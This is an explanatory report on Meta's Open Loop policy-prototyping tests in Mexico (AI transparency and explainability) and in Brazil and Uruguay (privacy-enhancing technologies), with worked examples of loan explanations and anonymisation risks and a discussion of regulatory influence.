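# Open Loop in Latin America: Meta's tests of AI transparency and privacy rules in Mexico, Brazil and Uruguay

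## How a policy prototype is tested, and where Open Loop did it in Latin America

Open Loop is a programme of Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. With regulators and other partners, it drafts rules or guidance for new technology, has companies they would apply to try the drafts on their own products before anyone adopts them, and reports the results. This method is called policy prototyping, and the draft being tested, the policy prototype, has no legal force. Open Loop has run such programmes in Europe, Asia and the United States, and between 2021 and 2023 it ran three in Latin America, in Mexico, Brazil and Uruguay.

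Of the three programmes, only the Mexican one concerned AI transparency. Brazil and Uruguay had twin programmes, and Open Loop's *Program Overview* lists both under privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which are techniques that let organisations use data while reducing what the data reveal about individuals. Confusingly, Open Loop's home page describes the Mexican programme under the heading "Singapore". A separate Singapore programme on the same subject ran from April 2020 to March 2021 with 12 companies from the Asia-Pacific region, according to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping*.

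Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced Open Loop in January 2021 in *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation*. By then, the Singapore programme was under way, and Open Loop had just finished a European one in which ten companies tried out a draft law on AI risk assessment. Open Loop describes itself as "supported by Meta" and gives no further detail about its funding. Its partner Demos Helsinki is more direct in *Experimental governance meets emerging tech*, calling the programme "initiated and led by Meta".

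Meta can do more than fund a test. In the Asia-Pacific programme it designed and facilitated the test, and it is also listed as a participating company. Norberto Andrade, who had announced Open Loop the year before as Facebook's policy lead for digital and AI ethics, wrote the report on the results, *AI Transparency & Explainability* (Andrade 2022). So Meta organised the test, took part in it and evaluated it, and rules of this kind would also bind Meta. This is a reason to read the reports as Meta's account of its own work and to give extra weight to whatever an outside party confirms, though it doesn't discredit any particular finding.

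A test ends with a report containing recommendations, which Open Loop wants lawmakers to use. Open Loop's largest programme, with over 60 participants, dealt with the European Union's AI Act, and one of its stated goals was to inform the negotiations and the law's final drafting.

### The procedure

Open Loop's *How we work* says the method has four steps but lists five. The text was written after the Latin American tests, since its last step mentions a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, that Open Loop took up only in late 2023. It is therefore a less certain guide to what happened in each country than to the method itself. However, the 2021 announcement gives much the same sequence in rougher form: draft, test, revise, recommend.

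The team first analyzes the problem. It establishes where the rule stands in the policy process and what the regulator wants from it, which might be more innovation, stronger rights for users or lower compliance costs. It also identifies requirements that look unclear, technically unfeasible or expensive. This step does not direct the team to look for requirements that seem too weak, though a weak rule might still fail later, when the team checks whether the prototype meets its goals.

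Next, Open Loop assembles partners and observers, ideally from four groups. Policymakers vet the outcomes and give strategic guidance, academics supply knowledge of the subject, civil society organisations contribute the perspective of consumers and citizens affected by the technology, and companies do the testing. The partner lists on the three Latin American programme pages are narrower than this. None includes a consumer association, though the local organisations that worked with Meta may have filled part of that role.

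The partners then write the prototype, usually starting from an existing text such as a bill, a governance framework or an industry guideline. In the Asia-Pacific programme, they condensed Singapore's voluntary AI governance framework and its self-assessment guide. The prototype comes with a playbook, which explains to participating companies how to follow it and includes examples and further resources, and a test framework, which sets out how to judge whether the prototype achieves what its drafters wanted.

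Open Loop's prototypes vary in how closely they resemble law. The European companies worked with a prototype statute and a playbook. In Brazil and Uruguay, Open Loop tested the playbook itself. Companies that can follow a manual easily may still struggle with a binding rule on the same subject, so some of these prototype tests are more ambitious than others.

In the fourth step the companies try the prototype, and Open Loop examines five things:

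- clarity, meaning whether participants understand what the prototype asks of them;
- effectiveness, meaning whether following it achieves its goals;
- the cost of complying with it and of enforcing it;
- its effects on different groups;
- unintended consequences.

The list has varied between programmes. The Asia-Pacific test looked at clarity, effectiveness and what Andrade calls actionability, meaning whether the text gives readers what they need to carry it out.

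That programme also best illustrates what "trying" a prototype involves. Each company first decided on the audience, setting, purpose and content of an explanation of its AI system. It then built the explanation while Open Loop observed remotely through an app, a method called "mobile ethnography". In regular "missions", the companies answered questions, did small tasks, uploaded short videos or sat for interviews. Finally, they designed an interface for the explanation and tested it on representatives of the intended audience. During the programme, they had mentoring, a technical platform and a toolkit of explanation techniques.

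The companies found the text clear but asked for guidance broken down by type of reader and use case. They also discussed where openness about a system conflicts with security, accuracy or trade secrets, and where disclosing more does not improve users' understanding.

A test like this is good at finding unclear wording, because confused readers can usually point to the sentence that confused them. It is weaker on the other criteria. Participants who get free mentoring will find compliance cheaper than a firm that gets only the text, and nobody in a prototype faces a fine. On effectiveness, Andrade credits the prototype with making developers more aware of their responsibilities and giving them high-level guidelines. These benefit the companies, but they do not show that the people affected by an AI decision understood it any better. Companies can also only guess at many of the effects on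 other groups.

The last step is evaluation and a report. Speed matters because the tests are meant to inform rules before lawmakers settle them. The first European report came out two months after testing ended, but the Brazilian one took a year, the Asia-Pacific one 16 months and the Mexican one two years.

### How a prototype differs from a sandbox and a consultation

People sometimes call these tests sandboxes. Claudia Del Pozo's speaker biography in the Inter-American Dialogue's *After the Vote* credits Del Pozo with coordinating a "sandbox" on transparent and explainable AI in Mexico and another on PETs in Uruguay. Both topics are correct, but "sandbox" usually means something other than a test of a policy prototype.

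In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises tests of real products under agreed, temporary conditions, often waiving some existing rule. The OECD notes in *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* that the term has no universally accepted definition. It describes sandboxes as more institutionalised than policy prototyping and similar experiments, and as usually led by regulators and tied to their supervision. A policy prototype is not tied to a regulator's supervision, and its participants remain subject to all existing law throughout.

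Another difference is that a sandbox mostly tests a product and leaves the rule unchanged, while policy prototyping tests a draft rule that the testers hope to change. Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* that sandboxes take policy "for granted". One of their examples is a sandbox for AI projects that process personal data, set up by Colombia's Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, which enforces data protection law. Companies adapt to the law by assessing privacy risks before they build anything, working safeguards into the design, and getting feedback from the regulator's officials.

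Sandboxes and policy prototypes overlap. The Colombian regulator also stood to learn from its sandbox where the law might need adjusting, and the OECD describes sandboxes in several countries that inform future rules. Open Loop, which has a stake in prototyping, produced the 2023 comparison with Demos Helsinki. Its two examples of prototyping were run by government bodies, the US Food and Drug Administration and Singapore's health ministry, whereas a company, Meta, convenes Open Loop.

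A policy prototype also differs from a public consultation, in which a government publishes a draft and invites comments, typically from anyone. Most of those comments are predictions based on reading the text. Participants in a prototype can report what happened when they tried to follow the draft, which is better evidence, but it comes from a small group recruited by the organisers.

Andrade and colleagues worry that some consultations are token exercises that lend outside approval to decisions already made. They propose looking at how early and how often the organisers consult people, how varied those people are, and whether the discussion has any effect. These are fair questions to ask about Open Loop too, and a group of only nine or ten organisations limits how varied the participants can be.

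### Transparency and explainability

The Mexican programme covered both transparency and explainability. Transparency means telling people that an AI system is in use, what it does and what data it relies on. Explainability means being able to give understandable reasons for the system's outputs or decisions.

Suppose a bank tells every loan applicant that software scores their application by estimating the risk of default from their income and repayment history. The bank is being transparent about the system. But if it turns an applicant down and nobody at the bank can work out which of those facts counted against them, the applicant still doesn't know why they were rejected.

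The missing part has legal weight. People who know the concrete reasons for a decision can contest it and exercise rights such as due process, a connection that United Nations report A/78/310 draws explicitly. Usage is looser than these definitions suggest, however. Páez (2025), in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, points out that ethical guidelines for AI constantly invoke algorithmic transparency although no standard definition of a transparent algorithm exists. Páez is also sceptical of the common claim that transparency makes people trust AI, and regards it as closer to an assumption than a finding. (More trust was one of the goals that companies in the Asia-Pacific test gave for their explanations.)

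### The three programmes

The dates and numbers below come from Open Loop's own programme pages: *AI Transparency & Explainability* for Mexico, and two pages both titled *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, one for Brazil and one for Uruguay. The home page also lists the months of publication for Mexico and Brazil.

| | Mexico | Brazil | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | AI transparency and explainability | PETs | PETs |
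| Testing | February to August 2021 | September 2022 to April 2023 | September 2022 to April 2023 |
| Participants | 10 companies | 9 organisations | 10 organisations |
| Partners with Meta | C Minds; Inter-American Development Bank | Instituto Liberdade Digital | C Minds; Inter-American Development Bank |
| Public bodies | INAI (support) | ANPD and the secretariat of the national AI strategy (observers) | AGESIC and URCDP (collaborators) |
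| Report | August 2023 | April 2024 | 2024 |

The Eon Resilience Lab of C Minds, a Mexican organisation, ran the Mexican and Uruguayan programmes with Meta. The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region, joined the Mexican programme through fAIr LAC, its initiative on responsible AI. Open Loop describes the bank as a collaborator in Uruguay, but *Open Loop Program*, a page from the Uruguayan university UTEC, lists the bank and its innovation arm, IDB Lab, among the leaders. The UTEC page also confirms, from outside Meta, that the test was about PETs and was meant to produce recommendations for public policy.

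The public bodies were involved to different degrees, which may not be clear from logos on a partner page. INAI, Mexico's institute for transparency, access to information and data protection (since abolished), gave the programme its "support". Open Loop calls the partnership instrumental in aligning the test with national standards, which does not mean that INAI endorsed the prototype. In Uruguay, the digital government agency, AGESIC, and the personal data regulator, URCDP, collaborated, which is the closest involvement Open Loop reports for any national authority in the three countries.

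Authorities were least involved in Brazil, where the data protection authority (ANPD) and the executive secretariat of the national AI strategy took part only as observers. But the ANPD was willing to experiment, since it has also led its own pilot sandbox on AI and data protection (ANPD, 2024).

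## Mexico: drafting and testing rules on AI transparency and explainability

The ten companies in the Mexican programme, all of which use AI, tested a governance framework, which served as the policy prototype, and its playbook. According to Open Loop, the prototype covers the transparency and explainability of AI systems, including automated decision-making (ADM). In ADM, a system makes decisions about people with little or no human involvement, such as refusing a loan without an employee reviewing the decision. The prototype isn't limited to ADM, so it would presumably also cover a shop's product recommendations, though explaining those matters much less.

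In its summary of the test, Open Loop makes four recommendations. It reports that the ten companies tested the prototype and gave feedback, but does not name the companies, describe how the team questioned them or list the prototype's individual requirements. It also gives no figures on what the companies found clear, useful or costly.

A note in the report on the Asia-Pacific test adds one detail. The companies there also received a technical guide, but nobody asked for their feedback on it, and Andrade refers readers interested in tests of such guides to the Mexican programme, among others. So in Mexico the playbook was itself under test. This is useful because a company can fail to follow a rule either because the rule is unclear or because the manual is bad, and a team that asks about each separately can tell which needs rewriting. (Andrade expected the Mexican report in 2022, but it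 came out a year later.)

Meta, C Minds and the Inter-American Development Bank developed the framework and playbook together, and Open Loop doesn't specify who did which part. It doesn't list INAI among the prototype's developers. The bank took part through fAIr LAC, its responsible AI initiative. Cabrol, González and colleagues write in *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* that the bank aims to build a common understanding of AI, its uses, its risks and possible ways to reduce them. The bank and C Minds also belong to fAIr LAC Jalisco, which promotes responsible uses of AI for social good in that state. Their partners there are the state government and the Tecnológico de Monterrey university in Guadalajara.

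### The four recommendations

Under the heading "Clarity and Effectiveness", Open Loop stresses clear communication, so that users and other stakeholders understand how an AI system works internally. This mostly restates the programme's aim of promoting transparency and explainability, and the advice requires no knowledge of the prototype. Open Loop also examines clarity and effectiveness when it tests a prototype, but it gives no verdict on either under this heading.

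Under the recommendation on "Viability", the benefits of transparency and explainability should outweigh the costs and effort. Any good rule should meet this condition, and a test could help establish whether this one did. For instance, the team could report how many hours each company spent on an explanation and whether fewer customers complained afterwards. Without such figures, this recommendation is also just an aim.

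The advice under "Comprehensive Explanations" is more specific. It is that companies should explain concisely and understandably the reasons behind their systems' decisions and how the systems process data. This may well be based on what happened in the test, though the drafters could also have believed it beforehand. The heading also fits the advice poorly, since a comprehensive account of how a model processes data is rarely concise.

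The last recommendation is to build the messages into the steps users take through the product, with notifications and visual aids. Of the four, it is the most likely to have come out of the test, because companies run into this problem when they try to fit an explanation into a real product. However, the Asia-Pacific companies gave much the same advice. The Mexican test began shortly before theirs ended, and its report appeared 13 months after theirs. The idea could have passed from one programme to the other, so their agreement is weak evidence that both groups discovered it independently.

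The last two recommendations are advice to companies. None of the four specifies which clauses of the prototype a legislator should keep, cut or reword.

### A constructed example: the refused loan

The following hypothetical case shows what the recommendations would involve in practice. It is not based on a real lender or taken from the Mexican test.

Lucía asks an online lender for 40,000 pesos. The lender's model estimates the chance that she will fail to repay, and the lender automatically refuses anyone above 12%. The model starts everyone at 7%. Two late card payments add 7 percentage points to Lucía's estimate, and debt repayments that take up 45% of her income add another 4. Three years in the same job subtract 1. Her final estimate is 17%, so the lender refuses the loan.

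Before she applied, she would have seen a notice, which is the transparency part:

> We use an AI system to decide on loan applications. It estimates the chance that you will not repay, using your income, debts, time in your job and repayment history. It can refuse an application without an employee looking at it. If it refuses yours, we will tell you why, and you can ask an employee to review the decision.

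With the refusal comes the explanation:

> We can't offer you this loan. Our system estimated a 17% chance that you would not repay it, and our limit is 12%. The main reason is two late card payments in the past six months. Your debt repayments, which take up 45% of your income, also counted against you. Without the late payments you would have been under the limit, but lower debts alone would not have been enough. You can reply to this message if our information is wrong or you want an employee to review the decision.

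The lender has to decide how much detail to include, and a shorter message could mislead Lucía even if everything in it is true. Suppose the lender cuts the two sentences about what would have changed the result. Lucía now sees two reasons. She can't undo the late payments, so she works on her debts, gets those 4 points removed, applies again and is refused again at 13%.

Giving more detail also causes problems. Few applicants would read a list of every factor and its weight. If the lender takes applicants' word for their income, publishing the exact limit and weights also shows them how much to exaggerate. This model is unusually easy to explain because it only adds and subtracts. With a more complex model, the lender would need a separate technique to estimate how much each factor counted, and if the estimate were wrong, Lucía would get a clear but false explanation of the decision.

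Timing also matters, because a notice before the application lets Lucía go elsewhere before she hands over her data. But she is in a hurry, and the more smoothly the notice blends into the form, the easier it is to click past. The advice to build messages into the user's journey carries that risk. If the notice arrives only with the refusal, she will probably read it, but too late to choose another lender. Sending the explanation only on request would be cheaper, but it would then reach only those who know they can ask.

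The lender also has to decide who each explanation is for. Lucía needs the reasons for the decision in her own case. The employee who reviews it needs the underlying records and the authority to overrule the system, or they will only be able to repeat the message she already received. A regulator may want to know whether the system refuses women more often than men with similar records, which no one can tell from Lucía's message alone.

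A real lender would also have to consider existing law. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says Mexico's consumer laws are relevant to AI particularly on transparency and misleading practices. The shortened message might raise questions about both.

### The Asia-Pacific test of the same subject

Open Loop's Asia-Pacific test, with 12 companies, used a different text and took place in different countries from the Mexican test, so its results can't replace the Mexican ones. They do show where companies can have difficulty.

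Andrade defines transparency as an outsider's ability to access the algorithm, the data or the trained model. This definition requires far more than telling people that a system is in use and what it does, and it helps explain why the companies worried about having to disclose source code.

Each company picked one of its own AI products or features. Traveloka, an Indonesian travel company, chose its hotel ranking, and a polytechnic in Singapore chose a chatbot for enrolling students. Meta chose a tool that lets Facebook users pick the friends and pages they want to see first. Bukalapak, an Indonesian online marketplace, chose the example closest to the loan case, a score it gives its sellers to filter out likely scammers.

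The companies then used a chart to plan their explanations. It listed four audiences (regulators, business partners, consumers and society at large), four settings, seven purposes and six kinds of content, such as the reasons for a result or evidence that the system is fair. Lucía's explanation would be for a consumer, giving the reasons for a result and helping her to challenge it. Each company had to plan two such scenarios, 24 in all. Andrade concludes that this overburdened the companies and recommends one scenario per company in future.

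Participants found the text easy to read, but their main difficulty was applying it to a product. One participant said, "The document lacks the details to fully put its guidance into practice." They wanted instructions for each stage of building an AI system, such as training and validation. They also asked for metrics to assess how explainable a system is, and for examples of unfair or unexplainable decisions and their consequences.

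Some participants found the "principle of equivalence" unclear. Under this principle, AI decisions should meet the same disclosure standards as human ones. The companies broadly accepted it for decisions with a significant impact on people's lives, but many thought the right standard depends on the context. The loan case also shows a difficulty with the principle, which would not require a bank's software to give reasons if its human loan officers never had to.

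The companies disagreed about whether openness threatens security. Some wanted to keep their algorithms partly opaque so that bad actors couldn't manipulate them. Others replied that an ordinary user needs much less detail than an attacker does. That seems right for most explanations, but less so for one that includes an exact cut-off. One participant said that decision trees, which are easy to follow, perform worse than "black box" models. Andrade adds that researchers contest this trade-off and cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can interpret from the start. Several companies also thought explainability should come before intellectual property where a system can seriously affect people's lives or safety.

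Some of their designs were inventive. Bukalapak suggested layered explanations that start simple and let readers get more detail. QSearch, a Taiwanese company that helps brands choose influencers, let clients change the factors its system uses and see the effect on its predictions. Nodeflux, an Indonesian computer vision company, demonstrated a feature that explains to customers why its facial recognition produced a false match.

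Halosis, which makes automated assistants for people selling goods on social media, chose a more debatable design. It wanted sellers to know that they were using AI, but called the feature a "virtual assistant" and marked it with a robot icon. The wording is simpler, but some sellers may not realise that it means AI.

The companies never tested their explanations on the people they were meant for, so the programme did not show whether the explanations worked for them. Andrade's executive summary lists such testing among the tasks of the final phase, but the companies lacked the time and resources for it, according to the chapter on that phase. Some companies instead presented drafts and mock-ups at a closing workshop, and not all the explanations were finished or built into a product. The companies advised making explanations visual, simple and frank about a system's limits, which is sensible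 but based on what developers believe about users.

The programme also did not establish how much explainability costs. One participant said its value was clear but the effort and cost were "unclear and uncertain", and Andrade recommends that industry and policymakers develop ways to estimate both.

### What ten companies can show

Ten companies are enough to find the most common problems with a rule's wording. If the ten were a random sample, and a quarter of all companies would misread a certain clause, the chance that at least one of the ten misread it would be 94%. For a clause that one company in 20 would misread, the chance would be only 40%, and that clause could still cause trouble when a law applies to thousands of firms.

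The ten companies were probably not a random sample, either. Companies that volunteer for a test of AI explanations are likely to know and care more about the subject than most, and may easily understand a passage that would confuse others. Their complaints about a clause are therefore stronger evidence that it is unclear than their silence is that it is clear. If even these companies can't understand a clause, the drafters should rewrite it.

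Ten companies can show what kinds of work a rule creates, such as engineering or legal review, and roughly how much each company had to do. They can't provide a reliable average cost for Mexican business. A bank that already documents its models and a start-up that buys its model from a supplier could have very different costs, and the ten may include only one or two of each kind. Even so, ten itemised estimates would help a regulator more than general advice that the benefits should outweigh the costs.

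Measuring the effect on users depends more on how many users see the explanations, and whether anyone checks what they understood, than on the number of companies. Open Loop's Mexican summary includes no results from users. Even one lender that refuses 2,000 people could send half of them the full version of Lucía's message and half the shortened one, then ask everyone what they would need to change to get the loan.

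## Brazil and Uruguay: testing guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies

The nine organisations in Brazil and the ten in Uruguay tested a playbook on PETs rather than explanations of AI decisions. Both subjects are part of data governance, and a lender like Lucía's has to deal with each of them. The Government of Uruguay has addressed AI transparency and explainability separately, in recommendations on what to report and document about an AI system and how to handle requests for public information.

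The test in Uruguay involved AI through its choice of participants. According to UTEC, which took part, the programme was for start-ups, companies and public bodies that handle a lot of data and use AI, virtual reality or augmented reality. One of its aims was to explore how the prototype would work "in a metaverse context", meaning the shared virtual worlds Meta was then building. Open Loop's summaries of the results don't mention the metaverse.

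UTEC also gives the programme's length as three months, although Open Loop's dates span eight. Three months is enough to assess a dataset and choose a technique, but probably too short for most organisations to deploy an unfamiliar technique and see whether it keeps working.

### From a legal duty to a technique

The playbook was meant to help an organisation choose a suitable PET, starting from what data protection law expects of it. Before choosing, the organisation carries out a risk assessment, in which it works out who might be able to identify people in its data.

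The right privacy technique depends on the risk, even when the legal duty and the data are the same. For example, a university studying why students drop out must by law use no more personal data than it needs. If only two of its own analysts will see the records, replacing names with codes and restricting access may be enough. If it wants to publish the figures, a classmate might recognise someone on a small course, so it should probably release only rounded or slightly altered totals.

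Organisations need help with this because most data protection laws, including Brazil's (the LGPD), have no express provision on PETs, which Future of Privacy Forum's *CPDP LatAm 2024* (2024) reports as one finding from the Brazilian test. A company therefore has to infer how PETs fit the law from a general principle, such as collecting as little data as possible, or from a duty to anonymise.

Open Loop's summaries do not list the techniques in the playbook. Guidance from Brazil's management and innovation ministry, MGI's *Orientações para Privacidade desde a Concepção*, sorts PETs into four categories, including tools for encryption, decentralisation and accountability. These five techniques are common, though some specialists would call the first two ordinary data handling and not PETs:

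- Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes and keeps the key somewhere else. It protects people from casual readers and still lets the organisation follow one person's records over time. Anyone who gets the key can undo it, so the organisation has to guard the key and keep treating the data as personal.
- Generalisation replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age band for a date of birth. It hides each person in a group, at the cost of detail that an analyst may need.
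- Differential privacy adds random noise to results, so that they come out almost the same whether or not any one person is in the data. It protects people even from someone who knows a lot about them already, but the results are less accurate.
- Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Two banks could count the customers they share without exchanging lists. It takes far more computing than pooling the data would, and the result itself can still give something away.
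- A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It is fast, but it needs particular hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found leaks in such hardware.

Differential privacy is the only one of the five with a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on what an attacker knows. The strength of the guarantee depends on a setting called epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.1, one person's presence can raise the probability of any given result by at most about 11%. For a simple count, the usual way of achieving this produces an average error of 10, which hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but makes a count of five useless.

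Real analyses are less predictable than a single count. In a talk listed in USENIX's *PEPR '24 Conference Program* (2024), the Google engineer Vadym Doroshenko says the data loss, bias and variance that differential privacy causes are hard to predict because they depend on both the data and the settings. He presents an open-source module that estimates these effects beforehand. A company can learn from a playbook that differential privacy suits its problem, but it would still need something like this module to find out whether the results will be useful.

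### A constructed example: the pharmacy's customers

The following pharmacy and its customers are hypothetical. An online pharmacy in Montevideo wants to share data on its 12,000 customers with researchers. It deletes names and addresses and keeps one record per customer, with an age band, a district, a sex, the date of the last delivery and the medicine. Six age bands, 20 districts and two sexes make 240 combinations, so the average group has 50 customers. The groups are uneven, but the pharmacy checks that even the smallest has five. One of these is women aged 30 to 39 in the district of Peñarol:

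| Record | Age band | District | Sex | Last delivery | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | Peñarol | F | 3 March | Antihistamine |
| 2 | 30–39 | Peñarol | F | 9 March | Contraceptive |
| 3 | 30–39 | Peñarol | F | 14 March | Antidepressant |
| 4 | 30–39 | Peñarol | F | 21 March | Antibiotic |
| 5 | 30–39 | Peñarol | F | 28 March | Asthma inhaler |

Ana is one of the five. A colleague knows that she is 34, lives in Peñarol and uses this pharmacy. Five records fit, so a colleague who picks one at random has a one in five chance of picking Ana's. The chance is lower for customers in larger groups. Specialists call a group like this an equivalence class, and they say a dataset has k-anonymity, with k equal to five, when every group has at least five members.

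The researchers then ask for one more column, occupation. With 30 occupations there are 7,200 possible combinations, and the average group shrinks from 50 customers to fewer than two. Ana's group has two teachers, two nurses and one architect. The colleague knows that Ana is an architect, so he or she can now identify her record with certainty instead of having a one-in-five chance.

Leaving out the column isn't enough either. Suppose the pharmacy refuses the request, and a courier company later leaks its delivery log with names and dates. The log shows that Ana's last parcel from the pharmacy came on 14 March. Only one record in her group has that date, and it lists an antidepressant. The pharmacy had not counted delivery dates as identifying because it assumed outsiders didn't know them.

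Even with no extra column and no leak, the one-in-five limit applies only to the chance of picking the right record. If all five women took antidepressants, the colleague would learn that Ana takes them without knowing which record is hers.

The pharmacy could replace the delivery date with the year, which would protect Ana against this log. Or it could keep the records to itself and give the researchers only totals with random noise added. That would protect her against other leaks too, but tell the researchers very little about groups as small as hers.

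### Familiarity, obstacles and results

Open Loop collected its evidence through desk research, interviews, surveys and workshops. It says the two reports cover how familiar the organisations were with PETs, what kept them from using PETs and how the playbook performed. Its summaries don't include the number of organisations, out of 19, that had used a PET before, a ranking of the obstacles or a verdict on the playbook.

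Open Loop recommends public funding for off-the-shelf tools that small and medium organisations could use, perhaps because such organisations struggled to build their own. It also recommends dialogue to produce a "shared understanding of PETs", so participants may not have agreed on what the term covers.

Other sources point to similar obstacles in the region. The consultancy Access Partnership (2025) interviewed privacy leaders in several industries and found that cost, technical complexity and a lack of standardisation were holding back PETs in Latin America, and that many organisations saw them as a regulatory burden. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that a panel at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in July 2024, which included speakers from ANPD and the delivery company iFood, agreed that clear standards for anonymisation were an important step towards wider use. None of this measures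 what the 19 organisations knew or found difficult, but it makes the guesses more plausible.

Before Open Loop arrived in Uruguay, researchers at a Montevideo university had studied differential privacy, one of the techniques covered by the test, with support from CERTuy, as Universidad ORT Uruguay's *The technique that lets you learn everything about your customers* (2021) describes. CERTuy is the cybersecurity response team within AGESIC, the agency that collaborated on the test. This does not show that the ten Uruguayan participants knew any more about differential privacy than their Brazilian counterparts.

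Open Loop's summaries also show no differences between the countries. The home page says the Uruguayan report promotes PETs in "Uruguay's unique context", but the five recommendations for Uruguay are the same as those for Brazil, word for word. Because the two countries have different data protection laws, a test in each should have turned up at least one point that mattered more in one than in the other, though the organisations may have run into the same problems. The second set of recommendations therefore adds little to the evidence from the first.

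*Open Loop's new policy prototyping program in India* describes a later six-month test with over 50 companies, meant to examine the costs and limitations of PETs and what practical guidance on anonymisation might look like. Meta evidently still had these questions after the Latin American tests.

### What Open Loop asked of policymakers

The advice from Brazil and Uruguay is more useful to a legislator than the advice from Mexico, because most of it concerns things only a government can do.

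The most concrete recommendation is that policymakers should clarify that organisations may process data to make them less identifiable. The pharmacy has to process dates of birth to turn them into age bands, and data protection law generally requires a legal basis for any processing of personal data. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise the pharmacy to leave the records as they are, which would be worse for Ana. Explicit permission would remove that obstacle.

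However, the permission should have limits, because a company that collected data unlawfully could otherwise anonymise them and then use them legally. The Instituto Nacional de Proteção de Dados (INPD), a Brazilian association, raised this problem in 2024, when ANPD consulted the public on a draft study of anonymisation. In the responses published by ANPD (2024), INPD asks that the original processing must have been lawful and that the company must have told people it would anonymise their data, a condition that links PETs to transparency.

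Open Loop also recommends funding research and development of open-source PETs. This would help small firms, which can't afford specialists, but they would still have to choose the right settings. *The effects on local innovation arising from replicating the GDPR*, an article on Brazil's data protection law, argues that Western firms capture most of the economic gains from the Brazilian PETs market, and proposes requiring firms to buy some of what they need locally. Open-source tools would let Brazilian firms start without paying a foreign supplier, though foreign firms could use them too.

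The remaining two proposals are mostly about continuing the work, through dialogue among companies, regulators and others and through regulatory sandboxes. Open Loop wants to use sandboxes to explore the other recommendations "more thoroughly", and so accepts that a short test with nine or ten organisations could not resolve them. In a sandbox, a regulator could also watch a company apply a PET to real customer data for longer than three months.

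### The dispute over risk-based anonymisation

The fifth recommendation has the largest legal consequences. Open Loop wants the legal test for anonymisation to depend on the facts of each case, including whether the people who might realistically get access to the data could re-identify anyone.

If the pharmacy's table counts as anonymous, Ana can no longer demand that the pharmacy delete her record, because the LGPD does not apply to anonymised data unless someone reverses the process, as Mayer Brown's *Anonymization and Pseudonymization* (2024) explains. ANPD's draft study adds that organisations may keep irreversibly anonymised data indefinitely and use them for further compatible purposes.

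The main argument for a risk-based test is that a zero-risk standard is impossible to meet. One respondent to ANPD's consultation called absolute anonymisation a utopia and was glad that the regulator had not asked for it. INPD agreed that no technique can completely rule out re-identification. If the law required zero risk, almost no useful data about individuals would count as anonymised, and companies would have less reason to pay for PETs. Under the LGPD, the test is already whether someone could reverse the anonymisation with "reasonable efforts".

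The result of a risk-based test also depends on who has the data. The pharmacy's table is fairly safe with three researchers who have signed a contract and can only view it on the pharmacy's computers. It is dangerous on a public website, where anyone could compare it with a leaked delivery log. A rule based only on the table would have to treat both cases the same way.

The objection is that the company usually makes the assessment itself and benefits from finding the data anonymous. Because "realistically" is open to interpretation, it could describe identifiable data as anonymous without lying. The pharmacy could also honestly conclude in February that nobody outside had its delivery dates, and then the courier's log could leak in March. By then, copies of the table might be anywhere. Ana is also unlikely to complain, because she doesn't know the table exists.

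INPD had a related worry that the wording of ANPD's draft could give readers the impression that a company need only claim to have an anonymisation process to escape the law. INPD did not reject the risk-based approach, but it wanted companies to document the risks in an impact assessment and, for sensitive data such as health records, to have a team report on whether anonymisation was feasible. Another respondent, the Brazilian firm Hardprot, suggested that ANPD or the national standards institute, Inmetro, certify anonymisation products. Hardprot sells encryption and pseudonymisation, so it has an interest in certification, but an outside check would address the objection more directly than another internal document.

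ANPD's draft also exempted "irreversibly" anonymised data while describing anonymisation as a way of managing risk, and these two ideas are hard to reconcile. The exemption covers almost nothing if "irreversibly" means that nobody could ever be identified. If it means that the risk of identification is low enough, someone has to decide how low that is. A one-in-five chance of identifying someone might be acceptable for a table of shoe sizes, but not for one of antidepressant use. In its summaries, Open Loop doesn't propose a threshold or specify who should set one.

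Meta has a stake in this too. In a submission to the US government, Meta (2022) wrote that it was "investing heavily" in PETs and supported a national strategy to spread them. A company with large amounts of personal data and advanced PETs would gain more than most from a test that exempts data from the law once the company has reduced the risk of identifying people. The risk-based test is still better than a standard no one can meet, but the objection is a strong reason not to let companies apply it unsupervised. For example, before the pharmacy could treat its table as anonymous, a regulator could require it to pay an independent team to try to find Ana, and to try again whenever a relevant dataset leaked.

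## Did the programmes influence regulation?

Open Loop runs its tests so that lawmakers will use the results. Public bodies took part in all three Latin American programmes, but taking part is a long way from changing a rule. Four kinds of evidence could show influence, from weakest to strongest:

1. A regulator took part, so it had a chance to learn something.
2. An official document cites the report, so somebody in government knew about it.
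3. A rule adopts wording or an idea from the report that did not already exist elsewhere.
4. Officials say that the test changed their decision.

A rule can resemble Open Loop's recommendations without having been influenced by them. The OECD adopted a principle called "transparency and explainability" in 2019, two years before the Mexican test, and a government that requires companies to explain their AI systems could have taken the idea from there. A law requiring companies to build explanations into the steps of using a product, as Open Loop recommends, would be stronger evidence of influence, because few laws go into such detail. Timing can't prove influence on its own, but it can show there was none if the rule predates the report.

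These criteria can miss influence. An official might pick up an idea at a workshop and never say where it came from. If a regulator drops a requirement because companies couldn't follow it in a test, the final rule won't show that the test influenced it.

### Mexico

There is only the weakest kind of evidence that the programme influenced regulation in Mexico. INAI supported the programme, and Open Loop says this helped align the test with national standards, but that would mean INAI influenced the programme rather than the reverse. Open Loop does not claim on its programme page that Mexican law changed as a result, and web searches found no official Mexican documents that name Open Loop.

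INAI published recommendations on AI and personal data in 2022, after the test had ended but before the report came out. It could have used what it had seen in the test, but not the published findings. It also had earlier material to work from. According to UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), INAI had helped write two guides on AI for a network of Ibero-American data protection authorities, both published before the test.

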